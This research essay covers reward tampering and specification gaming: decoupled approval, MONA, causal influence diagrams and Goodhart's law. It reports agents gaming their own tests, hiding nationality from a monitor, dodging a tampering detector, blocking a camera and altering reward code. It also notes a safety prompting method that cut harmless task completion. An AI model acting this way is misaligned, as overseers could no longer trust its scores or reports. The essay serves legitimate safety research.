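The researchers measure tampering by comparing the value the simulation wrote with the value the agent read. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in place, so they recommend comparing the agent's corruption and task score with a baseline agent's.

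Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several kinds of agent in this world. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and read values ever differed by more than 10. An agent with a secure reward channel had nothing to gain from the blocks but still met this criterion in 6% of episodes, compared with 78% for a standard agent. The standard agent typically went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

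### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues first replaced reward with *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of an action, including its long-term consequences. The agent can then maximise approval for its next action without considering later steps. It gains nothing by walking across the room to reach a block. In training, it gathered apples until its route happened to bring it close to a block, which it then picked up.

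*Decoupled approval* removes this remaining gain. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. The feedback changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

In a made-up example, the supervisor's approval is 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for throwing a block, but throwing the block adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives. If the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, throwing the block scores 100 and picking up the apple scores 1. Now suppose that the agent asks about a separately drawn action, and throws the block with probability p. The average feedback is then

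picking up the apple: 1 + 100p

throwing the block: 0 + 100p

The apple is ahead by 1 whatever p is. The agent may still throw the block sometimes, but the inflated feedback benefits both answers equally.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for *policy gradients*, a training method that makes an action more likely in proportion to its feedback. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval for asking about action k in state s, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k | s) the change to the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The average update is

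E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering. The equation holds only if c is independent of k, so the agent draws the two actions separately.

The table gives the results for the apple task. The intended reward is the average value of the apples the agent actually collected.

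| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

One-step approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling then removed at least half of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of the agent with the secure channel. These figures are averages over only two random seeds, although most rates differed by less than three percentage points between them.

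The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the agent's reward when it detected tampering and ended the episode if its confidence was high enough. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not depend on detecting tampering, and the simulated supervisor in these experiments gave no penalty for tampering.

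The Q-learning version needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, although the feedback was the same. Uesato and colleagues conclude that designers cannot tell from the feedback alone what an algorithm optimises. The agents that learned to cooperate with their past selves also support this conclusion.

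The proof assumes that tampering raises the feedback for every question equally. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback only for questions about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. The researchers consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, and suggest that the method may work without it if the agent rarely chooses such actions. The supervisor must also judge actions that nobody carries out, which is harder than judging results. In these experiments, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, too many for people to give feedback on.

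### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (2025) also relies on one-step approval, but without the separately drawn question. In its diagram for a single decision, the only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so an action that only sets up a later reward hack earns nothing. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The difference is that ordinary training gives an early action credit for later rewards.

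In the programming environment, a language model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rates whether each test is correct and valid, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passes, with a penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was often writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, and this result held across ten random seeds.

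In the second environment, a language model summarises a loan application and then decides, from its summary alone, whether to accept it. The researchers labelled all Welsh applicants "accept" and all English ones "reject", so nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

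The model trained with MONA scored about that much, and the ordinarily trained model scored more. The ordinarily trained model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's reward stayed about the same.

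In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, which means the penalty does not explain why the model hid the information. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. This differs slightly from taping a picture over a lens, because the camera controls when the episode ends, not the reward for each box.

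With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents that optimised over longer periods learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate planning period gave good performance without blocking. The agent could safely plan over a longer period if blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one.

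A method could also appear to work because the agent never tries the bad strategy. To check, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box about as quickly as an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA removes the reward for blocking the camera rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering that strategy.

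Ordinary training does not always find an available reward hack. In a fourth environment, which gave inconclusive results, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have taken turns winning for a penny, and the researchers expected them to learn this under ordinary training. The models tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their opening bids, and earned more when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

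### When approval depends on the outcome

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a second model that was no longer learning, and used the reward from its decision as the approval. The first model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this led the second model to decide "correctly".

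In the diagram, the new approval adds a path from the summary through the second model's decision to the approval node, so the first model now has an incentive to influence that decision. Training still covers only one step, but the reward for that step depends on a later outcome. The researchers therefore recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without seeing what it leads to. They also warn against relying on a more powerful predictor. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer how the model would earn it.

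MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, so how much performance it gives up depends on how good that foresight is. The paper proves that if approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, and so will be optimal if the expert is.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. In 2025 the researchers thought that current systems probably did not need MONA, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that by September 2026 AI agents often cheated on automated tests. Some of that cheating consists of writing in the expected answers, which one-step training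 would not prevent.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when approval has to be learned. Heath began with data the original team had released for agents with neural networks, and did not repeat the full training runs. In that data, an agent trained the ordinary way blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and accurate approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

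Heath then replaced the accurate approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This does not show that learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the results come from a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to block a camera. With more training, it might learn either to do the task or to block the camera.

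### What the designers knew in advance

All of these environments are small or simple. The recommender has ten types of user, the camera grid has sixteen squares, and the programming and loan tasks each take two steps. REALab looks more like the physical world, but its rewards are still stored in a pair of blocks that the researchers placed.

In every case, the designers could measure tampering only because they knew where it could occur. Uesato and colleagues could count tampering because the simulation recorded both the value it had written and the value the agent read. The researchers in the loan experiment found the hidden signal because they knew to change only the nationality. Outside a test, a designer who has not thought of a form of tampering would not know which comparison to make.

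Some of the designs also need this knowledge during training. Farquhar and colleagues had to decide in advance to protect users' preferences, and one of Heath's classifiers learned from examples of the hack. Decoupled approval and MONA have the advantage of not needing a list of ways to tamper, but they do need approval that tampering has not already distorted. In REALab, the approval came from a network that had learned from secure rewards, and in the camera grid, the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task correctly. The designers had less help in the programming environment, because the model that rated the tests was not checking for the flaw that the agent exploited under ordinary training. MONA still prevented the hack there, but the researchers had designed the task so that the hack needed both steps.

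## Can the framework tell choosing a high-scoring option from interfering with the score?

The researchers in these experiments had all decided beforehand which part of their simulation was the measure and which was the task. Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram has to make the same decision. Once they have, the diagram and its functions can distinguish an agent that picks the highest-scoring option from one that changes how the scoring works. A small invented example shows this, and also how easily the distinction can be lost.

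A program scores an agent's output. The agent can do the job well ("work"), produce flawed output that the program overrates ("exploit"), or produce poor output and rewrite the program ("edit").

| Action | Output | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Good | Intact | 6 |
| Exploit | Flawed | Intact | 8 |
| Edit | Poor | Altered | 10 |

The intact program gives poor output a score of 0, while the altered program gives every output a 10. In the diagram, arrows run from the decision to both the output and the program, and from each of these to the score.

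We check for an instrumental control incentive by keeping the agent's best choice but giving one variable the value it would have had under another action. The last two columns do this with "work" as the other action.

| Available actions | Best choice | Score | Score with the output from "work" | Score with the program as "work" leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, exploit, edit | Edit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
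| Work, exploit | Exploit | 8 | 6 | 8 |

When the agent can edit the program, it has an incentive to do so but none to choose a particular output, since the altered program gives every output a 10. When it can't, it has an incentive to choose a high-scoring output instead. The model therefore separates tampering from gaming, as a designer would want.

The graph alone cannot distinguish choosing a high-scoring option from interfering with the score. It has one path through the output and another through the program, so it admits an incentive to influence either one in both cases. A designer who is sure that no action can affect the program can delete the arrow to it, and the graph then rules out an incentive there. Otherwise, the designer needs the model's probabilities and utilities to distinguish the two.

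Even with the numbers, the two incentives often occur together. On the grid with adjustable rewards, the standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects a diamond and two rocks, for 3 per step. With the original values, the same collection would earn 2 − 1 = 1. With the new values and an empty goal area, the agent would earn 0, so it has an incentive to influence both the reward function and the objects. The two incentives are separate in the scoring example only because the altered program ignores the output.

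An incentive on the program also doesn't mean that the agent will alter it. If the altered program gave every option a score of 7, the incentive would remain, but the agent would leave the program intact and exploit it to score 8.

Gaming is harder to pick out than tampering. Suppose the designers correct the program so that flawed output scores 1, and editing is impossible. The agent works and scores 6, but it still has an incentive on its output, because flawed output would have scored less. So an honest agent and one that exploits the program have the same incentive on the same node. A modeller could separate them by splitting the output into its real quality and the feature that the program overrates, but a designer who can name that feature can often stop rewarding it.

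### Merging and fixing the measure

Now suppose a modeller combines the output and the program into one variable, "the state of the submission system". If this variable had taken its value under "work", an agent that edits would have scored 6 instead of 10, and an agent that exploits would have scored 6 instead of 8. Both have an incentive on the combined variable, so the framework no longer distinguishes editing from exploiting, even though the agent, its actions and its scores have not changed.

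Merging the program and its output into one variable also removes a remedy for tampering. With separate nodes, designers can use a path-specific objective that holds the program at its intact setting. "Edit" then scores 0, because the calculation applies the intact program to poor output. "Work" scores 6 and "exploit" scores 8, so the agent no longer tampers with the program but still games it by choosing "exploit". With the merged variable, holding the program fixed would also fix the output, and every action would get the same score.

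Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even if their designs remove the incentive to tamper with the reward, developers still face the problem of specifying a good reward function.

### Tampering depends on what the user intended

Everitt and colleagues hold that whether an agent tampers with its reward function depends on the user's intended conditions, not on the agent's incentives. They represent these conditions as a subset of all possible state-action pairs.

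A standard Markov decision process doesn't include this subset, so two users could mark different pairs as acceptable in the same grid, with the same moves and rewards. They would then disagree about whether the same agent had tampered, even though both were right about how the grid works.

So an agent can tamper without having an incentive to, and can have the incentive without tampering. An agent that plans with its current reward function and ignores later changes gains nothing by altering that function, but by this definition it tampers if its route happens to cross a value square. Conversely, the agent that would get 7 for editing and 8 for exploiting has an incentive to tamper with the program but never edits it.

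The definition of tampering is circular, because Everitt and colleagues say that the intended conditions typically include that the agent does not tamper with the reward function's source code or with the feedback that trains it. This isn't a problem in the grid example, where the conditions name particular squares. Elsewhere, somebody has to replace the word "tamper" with a list of things the agent must not do, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the user may hold some of the conditions only implicitly.

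Everitt and colleagues' examples from outside AI raise the same difficulty. In a 1954 experiment, Olds and Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button for stimulation until they forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues list this as a real case of interference with a reward function. They list virtual reality as a real case of observation tampering, since people use it partly to fool their own reward functions. But nobody designed human reward functions with an intended range of inputs. A modeller can supply one, perhaps by asking what a feeling evolved to track, but someone who puts on a headset for fun may see nothing improper in it.

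### Is observation tampering a kind of gaming?

The older terms reward hacking, reward corruption and specification gaming cover unintended reward that an agent gets for any reason, so they don't distinguish choosing a high-scoring option from interfering with the score. Everitt and colleagues at first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later count observation tampering as one kind of gaming. They add that other kinds of gaming don't change the link between the world and the reward function's input. For example, if a reward function gives too much reward to some states, the agent can simply visit them.

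These statements are compatible only if "gaming" has a narrower meaning in the introduction than later. In the narrower sense, a gaming agent doesn't interfere with any part of the reward process, while in the wider sense it may interfere with any part except the reward program.

| Case | Reward program | Link between the world and the program | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the scoring program | Altered | Intact | Reward function tampering |
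| Taping a picture over the lens | Intact | Altered | Observation tampering, and gaming in the wide sense |
| Producing output that the program overrates | Intact | Intact | Gaming in both senses |

The middle columns are more useful to a designer than the last one because they show what needs fixing. Scoring future outcomes with the current program removes the gain from editing that program, but it does not fix the other two cases. Dealing with a taped lens requires a measure that does not rely on the latest image alone, and correcting overrated output requires a better scoring program.

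### Choosing between faulty meters

The columns still rely on the modeller being able to tell an intact link from an altered one. Another made-up example shows that this ability can depend on which variables the modeller picks.

A program chooses one of three sites to develop. Its score is the reading from the meter at the site it chooses. Every site is worth 5, but the meters have errors of 0, 2 and 4, so they read 5, 7 and 9. The program has learned these readings from past scores, and it picks the site whose meter reads 9.

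One modeller gives each meter's error its own node. Choosing a site doesn't affect the meters, so no arrow runs from the choice to the errors. The program therefore picks the site with the highest score without having any incentive to control the errors.

Another modeller draws a single node, "error of the meter in use", with an arrow from the choice. This error is 4 at the site the program picks and would have been 0 at the site with the accurate meter. With an error of 0, the meter at the chosen site would have read 5 instead of 9. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the error, and appears to raise its score by making the measurement worse.

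Both modellers predict the same choice and the same readings, so no experiment could decide between their diagrams. An experiment could do so if one modeller had left out a real arrow and so missed a real incentive. The second modeller's calculation is not an artefact, because somebody could carry the accurate meter to the chosen site, and the reading would fall to 5.

The formal model of observation tampering in Everitt and colleagues allows both descriptions. In that model, an observation depends on a sensor setting and on the state of the world, which covers whatever the setting leaves out. If a modeller treats each site's meter error as part of the fixed rule that turns a location into a reading, the sensor setting never changes. If the modeller instead treats the error in use as the sensor setting, the program's choice changes that setting to 4.

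Everitt and colleagues would decide this by the range the owner intended. If the owner meant all three meters to count, the program has done what the owner asked. If the owner assumed that errors would stay below 1, it has tampered. The diagram does not include the intended range. The same problem arises when students enrol with the most lenient examiner or companies shop around for an auditor. Whether this is cheating depends on the rules about who may choose, and people argue about it when the rules don't cover the case.

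### Selecting and intervening

Writers on Goodhart's law have made a distinction that looks much like the one between gaming and tampering. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify such failures by how they arise in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can only see a metric M, and so accepts only states where M is above some threshold.

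Two kinds of failure need nothing more than this selection. In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise:

M = G + noise

States with a high M then tend to have a lot of noise as well as a high G. The three meters are an extreme case, because G is 5 everywhere and choosing the highest reading selects only for error. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches states where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

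*Causal* Goodhart requires somebody to intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways to do so:

- *Shared cause:* a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, which affect their scores on two different tests. The scores on one test then probably say less about the scores on the other.
- *Intermediary:* somebody sets a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, so that the metric no longer depends on the goal.
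- *Metric manipulation:* somebody sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

Some of this fits tampering well. Putting a picture over the lens is an intermediary intervention, because the camera's image lies between the diamonds and the reward. Changing the reward program so that it gives everything a reward of 10 is close to metric manipulation.

But the fit is not good enough to define tampering. Teaching test-taking skills is an intervention, but it isn't tampering with the tests. The "cobra effect" is harder to classify. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities pay a reward for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. Nobody has changed the payment rule or miscounted the snakes, so this is gaming. Yet Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as metric manipulation, because the breeders found and changed a cause of the metric that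 the authorities had overlooked. "Exploit" would belong in the same category if the agent produced its flawed output by changing something the program's designers had not considered.

An agent that acts is nearly always intervening on something, so a designer learns more by asking what it intervened on than whether it intervened. The answer again depends on the modeller's variables. If the three meters' errors are separate variables, the program is selecting among meters, but if the model has a single variable for the "error of the meter in use", the same choice is an intervention on the error.

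The labels vary between papers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "causal Goodhart" for a case of pure selection. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A learned reward model may favour length, and choosing the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme would not class this mistake as causal, because nobody has intervened and the regulator has only overlooked a shared cause of length and quality. The 2022 paper uses "adversarial" only for a system that actively manipulates the proxy, which was not expected of the models it studied.

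The distinction still matters for repairs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to overcome with Bayesian reasoning, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Each claim is partly right. An owner who knows roughly how much these meters err can discount a reading of 9 and avoid disappointment, but still can't reliably identify the best site with an inexact meter. No discount helps after an edit that gives everything 10, because the score then carries no information about the output. A score of 8 from the intact program at least distinguishes flawed output from poor output, and designers can use it to find out what they are overrating.

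### Nodes for mechanisms

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses experiments to try to reduce the modeller's discretion. It gives every ordinary variable a *mechanism node*, which specifies how that variable depends on its parents. The mechanism node for a decision is the agent's decision rule.

Its main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the ice makes it slip the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Going right therefore leads to the cheese with probability

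0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The mouse will switch to going left. In the diagram, this appears as an arrow from the mechanism node for finding cheese to the mouse's decision rule. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese on a single occasion after the mouse has finished learning, the rule stays the same.

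The paper defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It proves that enough experiments of this kind will identify the decisions, the utilities and the arrows, given a list of variables and some assumptions, including that agents choose optimally. The modeller then doesn't have to guess which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

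An owner could also run such an experiment on the meters by swapping the accurate one with the one that reads 4 too high and letting the program learn again. The program would move to the site that now has the faulty meter, whichever diagram the modeller drew, so the owner would know that its choice follows the errors. But a program that follows true values would respond in the same way to changes in those values. The experiment therefore shows what the choice depends on, but not whether that dependence is improper.

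Mechanism nodes can also show influence that an ordinary diagram leaves out. An example is the recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from its user's original opinions, which seems to have no incentive to change anyone's mind. But if designers trained the click predictor on past users, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictor, which would change the recommender's policy. This dependence is shown by an arrow from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from there to the decision rule.

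*Discovering Agents* concludes that this case casts doubt on incentive analysis from graphs, since one graph can have two readings with different implications. Analysts can trust the method only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. The paper considers this assumption reasonable in many cases. It seems less reasonable when designers train a reward function on people's reactions, because the rule for computing reward then depends on how people respond. A diagram of such a system needs to show the learning process explicitly, as the diagrams of reward function tampering do.

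### What the experiments take as given

Experiments with mechanism nodes don't establish what belongs to the measure. In these diagrams, arrows may run from a mechanism to a variable or to another mechanism, but never from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. The paper's algorithm returns an error if it finds such an arrow. A scoring program can therefore be the mechanism behind the score only if the agent cannot rewrite it during the task. Otherwise the program must be an ordinary node, like the output, and nothing in the notation marks it as a measure.

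The method also relies on the modeller to choose the variables, and *Discovering Agents* acknowledges how much the results depend on that choice. If the modeller leaves out a utility but includes its parents, the method labels the parents as utilities. In the scoring example, a modeller who left out the score could conclude that the agent values an altered program for its own sake. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the method labels its children as decisions.

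The paper recommends choosing variables that represent something that matters, either as a means of influence or for its own sake. It should be clear how to measure and change them. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping. Variables should also be logically independent, so that a value of one never excludes a value of another by definition.

This last rule helps somewhat with the meters. It forbids a diagram that contains the choice, all three errors and the error of the meter in use, because the choice and the three errors determine the error of the meter in use by definition. It does not favour either of the shorter lists. The advice also doesn't clearly forbid merging the output with the scoring program, although a modeller who cares about tampering has an obvious reason to keep them separate.

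Merging two variables hid a difference in the scoring example, but a less detailed diagram can also reveal an incentive that a more detailed one misses. The paper describes a learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that follows the critic's advice. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent will find no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole does try to influence both. The paper's method finds two agents here, but the test for control incentives applies only to diagrams with one agent. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's estimates has a single agent with an incentive to influence both the state and the reward, as intuition suggests.

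Carey hoped that mechanism nodes might make incentives less sensitive to modelling choices, but thinks they only partly do. The answer still depends on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms.

The experiments can also be expensive. A policy that has stopped learning will not adapt to a changed world, so the paper counts the policy and its training process together as the agent. To find out whether a large model would respond to a different reward mechanism, designers might therefore have to retrain it for each change they test.

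### Do designers know which part is the measure?

The natural defence of the framework is that its users are rarely in doubt about the labels. Everitt and colleagues argue that the arrows in their diagrams often follow from how designers built the system, and much the same is true of labels. Designers who write a scoring program know which file it is in and have no reason to merge it with the agent's output. They can list the program, the memory that holds its results and the channel that delivers them, and count any unauthorised change to these as tampering.

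The defence works for software of this kind, so the scoring example shows only that a careless modeller can get a useless answer, as with any modelling method. Designers may still overlook a way for the agent to reach the program, but that happens because they don't know enough about the system, not because the word "measure" is ambiguous.

The defence is weaker when the measure includes a person. Suppose an agent explains its output to a human rater, who then gives it a higher mark. The explanation may have told the rater something true and relevant, or it may have flattered them. In both cases the path runs from the agent's message through the rater's state of mind to the score. The designers know that the rater is the measure, but they still have to say which changes in the rater they want, and a node labelled "rater's judgement" covers both good and bad changes. They could split that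 node into what the rater knows and how the rater feels, if they find a way to observe the two separately.

The defence also doesn't settle the case of the meters. The owner bought the meters and knows which objects they are, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether choosing a site with a faulty meter counts as changing the measurement. The owner has to state a rule, for example that a reading counts only if the meter agrees with a reference instrument to within 1. The third site's reading would then be invalid regardless of the diagram.

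Someone who has not yet settled on such a rule could draw the diagram in more than one way and treat an incentive in any version as a reason to look closer. This will produce some false alarms, but with the meters it would produce a useful warning, because the owner is about to pay for a site that is worth 5 and reads 9. The version with a node for the error in use also lets the owner hold that error fixed. If a path-specific objective sets it to 0, every site scores 5 and the program no longer prefers the faulty meter. To calculate those scores, though, the owner needs to know how far each meter is off, and could then simply correct the readings.

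## Do trained language models tamper where the diagram shows an incentive?

Causal influence diagrams describe agents that maximise a stated objective, but developers do not write an objective into a language model. They train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A diagram of that training may contain a path from the model's actions through the scoring program to the score. Whether the trained model uses that path depends on what training has taught it to pursue.

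### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained models usually do not tamper with their rewards. In one example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed. The robot might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

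Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but those agents may be pursuing something that always accompanies reward rather than reward itself. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours an agent that wants reward and one that heads for red things. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly. Turner says that if such proofs applied to people, their learning process could force them to cross the world for cocaine, but people can avoid this by never trying it.

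By this argument, an agent may learn to tamper if it comes across tampering early in training. That fits the results from REALab, where the blocks that stored the reward were within the agents' reach from the start.

In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano replied that a model that understands the world well will score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task, so training should come to favour pursuing reward. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might start to care about the task first, and then avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Christiano thought this would work only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

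Lukas Finnveden suggested that whether a model learns to pursue reward depends on how often the rewarded behaviour differs from the intended behaviour. If they differ only when the agent seizes control of its reward, the agent may never discover the difference. But human raters make small mistakes all the time, and a model that predicts what they will reward can score slightly higher on almost every task. Byrnes replied that a slight advantage may not be decisive, because training also favours some policies for other reasons.

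Finnveden's point seems particularly relevant to language models, whose graders are often wrong in predictable ways. Turner also said that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained to predict text. That text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so the model can reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a higher score. Experiments are needed to determine how much this happens.

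### Must a capable model know what its score depends on?

A model that pursues its score will tamper deliberately only if it knows how its actions affect the scoring. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that some agents must have learned the causal structure of their environment. They consider an agent that makes a single decision and adapts it when the environment changes. If the decision stays optimal under a large enough set of changes, the agent's choices across those changes contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

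A made-up example shows how this reconstruction works. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a light is on. An experimenter switches the light off with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If the light is on with probability p when nobody touches it, it is now on with probability

p × (1 − q)

The agent should guess "on" until p(1 − q) falls below one half. If it changes its guess when q reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, so the experimenter can learn p just by watching the agent's guesses. If changing a timer's setting changes the value of q at which the agent switches, the timer must affect the light.

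The theorem holds for almost all models. One exception is a model in which a variable changes an outcome's spread but not its average, since such a change need not affect the best decision. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

The theorem does not cover tampering, because it assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment. This is true of classifying an image but not of acting in a Markov decision process. The assumption may no longer be needed, judging by the title of a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The theorem also requires the agent to perform well under the relevant changes, so it does not imply that a model that has only dealt with an intact scorer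 has learned what would happen if somebody altered it.

If models do contain causal knowledge, designers might hope to extract it and use it to calculate a path-specific objective. Carey doubts that this is practical at present. Real systems do not respond well to every change in their environment, so they may lack the causal model the theorem describes. If they have one, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights that designers cannot easily read or change. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, so it gives no reason to think that an agent can answer the nested counterfactuals used to define an instrumental control incentive.

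### Testing intent in a chatbot

Researchers can sometimes learn what a model is trying to achieve from its behaviour, without reading its weights. Ward and colleagues' test of intent guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4, asking whether someone who thought they were having a heart attack should chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

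They also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys. It had therefore adopted an intermediate goal, which is the kind of behaviour an instrumental control incentive describes.

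Another example was harder to interpret. GPT-4 helped a user with a request that involved dangerous information, but refused when the user said they already had that knowledge. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user something dangerous. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the request was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. A test for tampering could have the same problem, because telling a model that its score is guaranteed also tells it that someone is scoring it.

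*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has models use causal influence diagrams themselves. Before acting, a model draws a diagram of its task. A program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles, and the model then receives it as text. At each step, the model finds its current position in the diagram, considers what its next action might lead to, and updates the diagram if it has learned something new.

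On a benchmark of harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47% of requests with this method, compared with 31% with an existing safety prompt. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54% to 42%. Some models completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks, mostly because they asked for permission before reading the user's messages. The diagrams in this study represent the user's task, with helpfulness and safety as the utilities. They do not include the process that scores the model, so the results are not evidence about tampering.

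### From flattery to altered tests

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a language model for reward function tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it altered in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This showed that learning to exploit tasks could lead to tampering, though it rarely did in that model.

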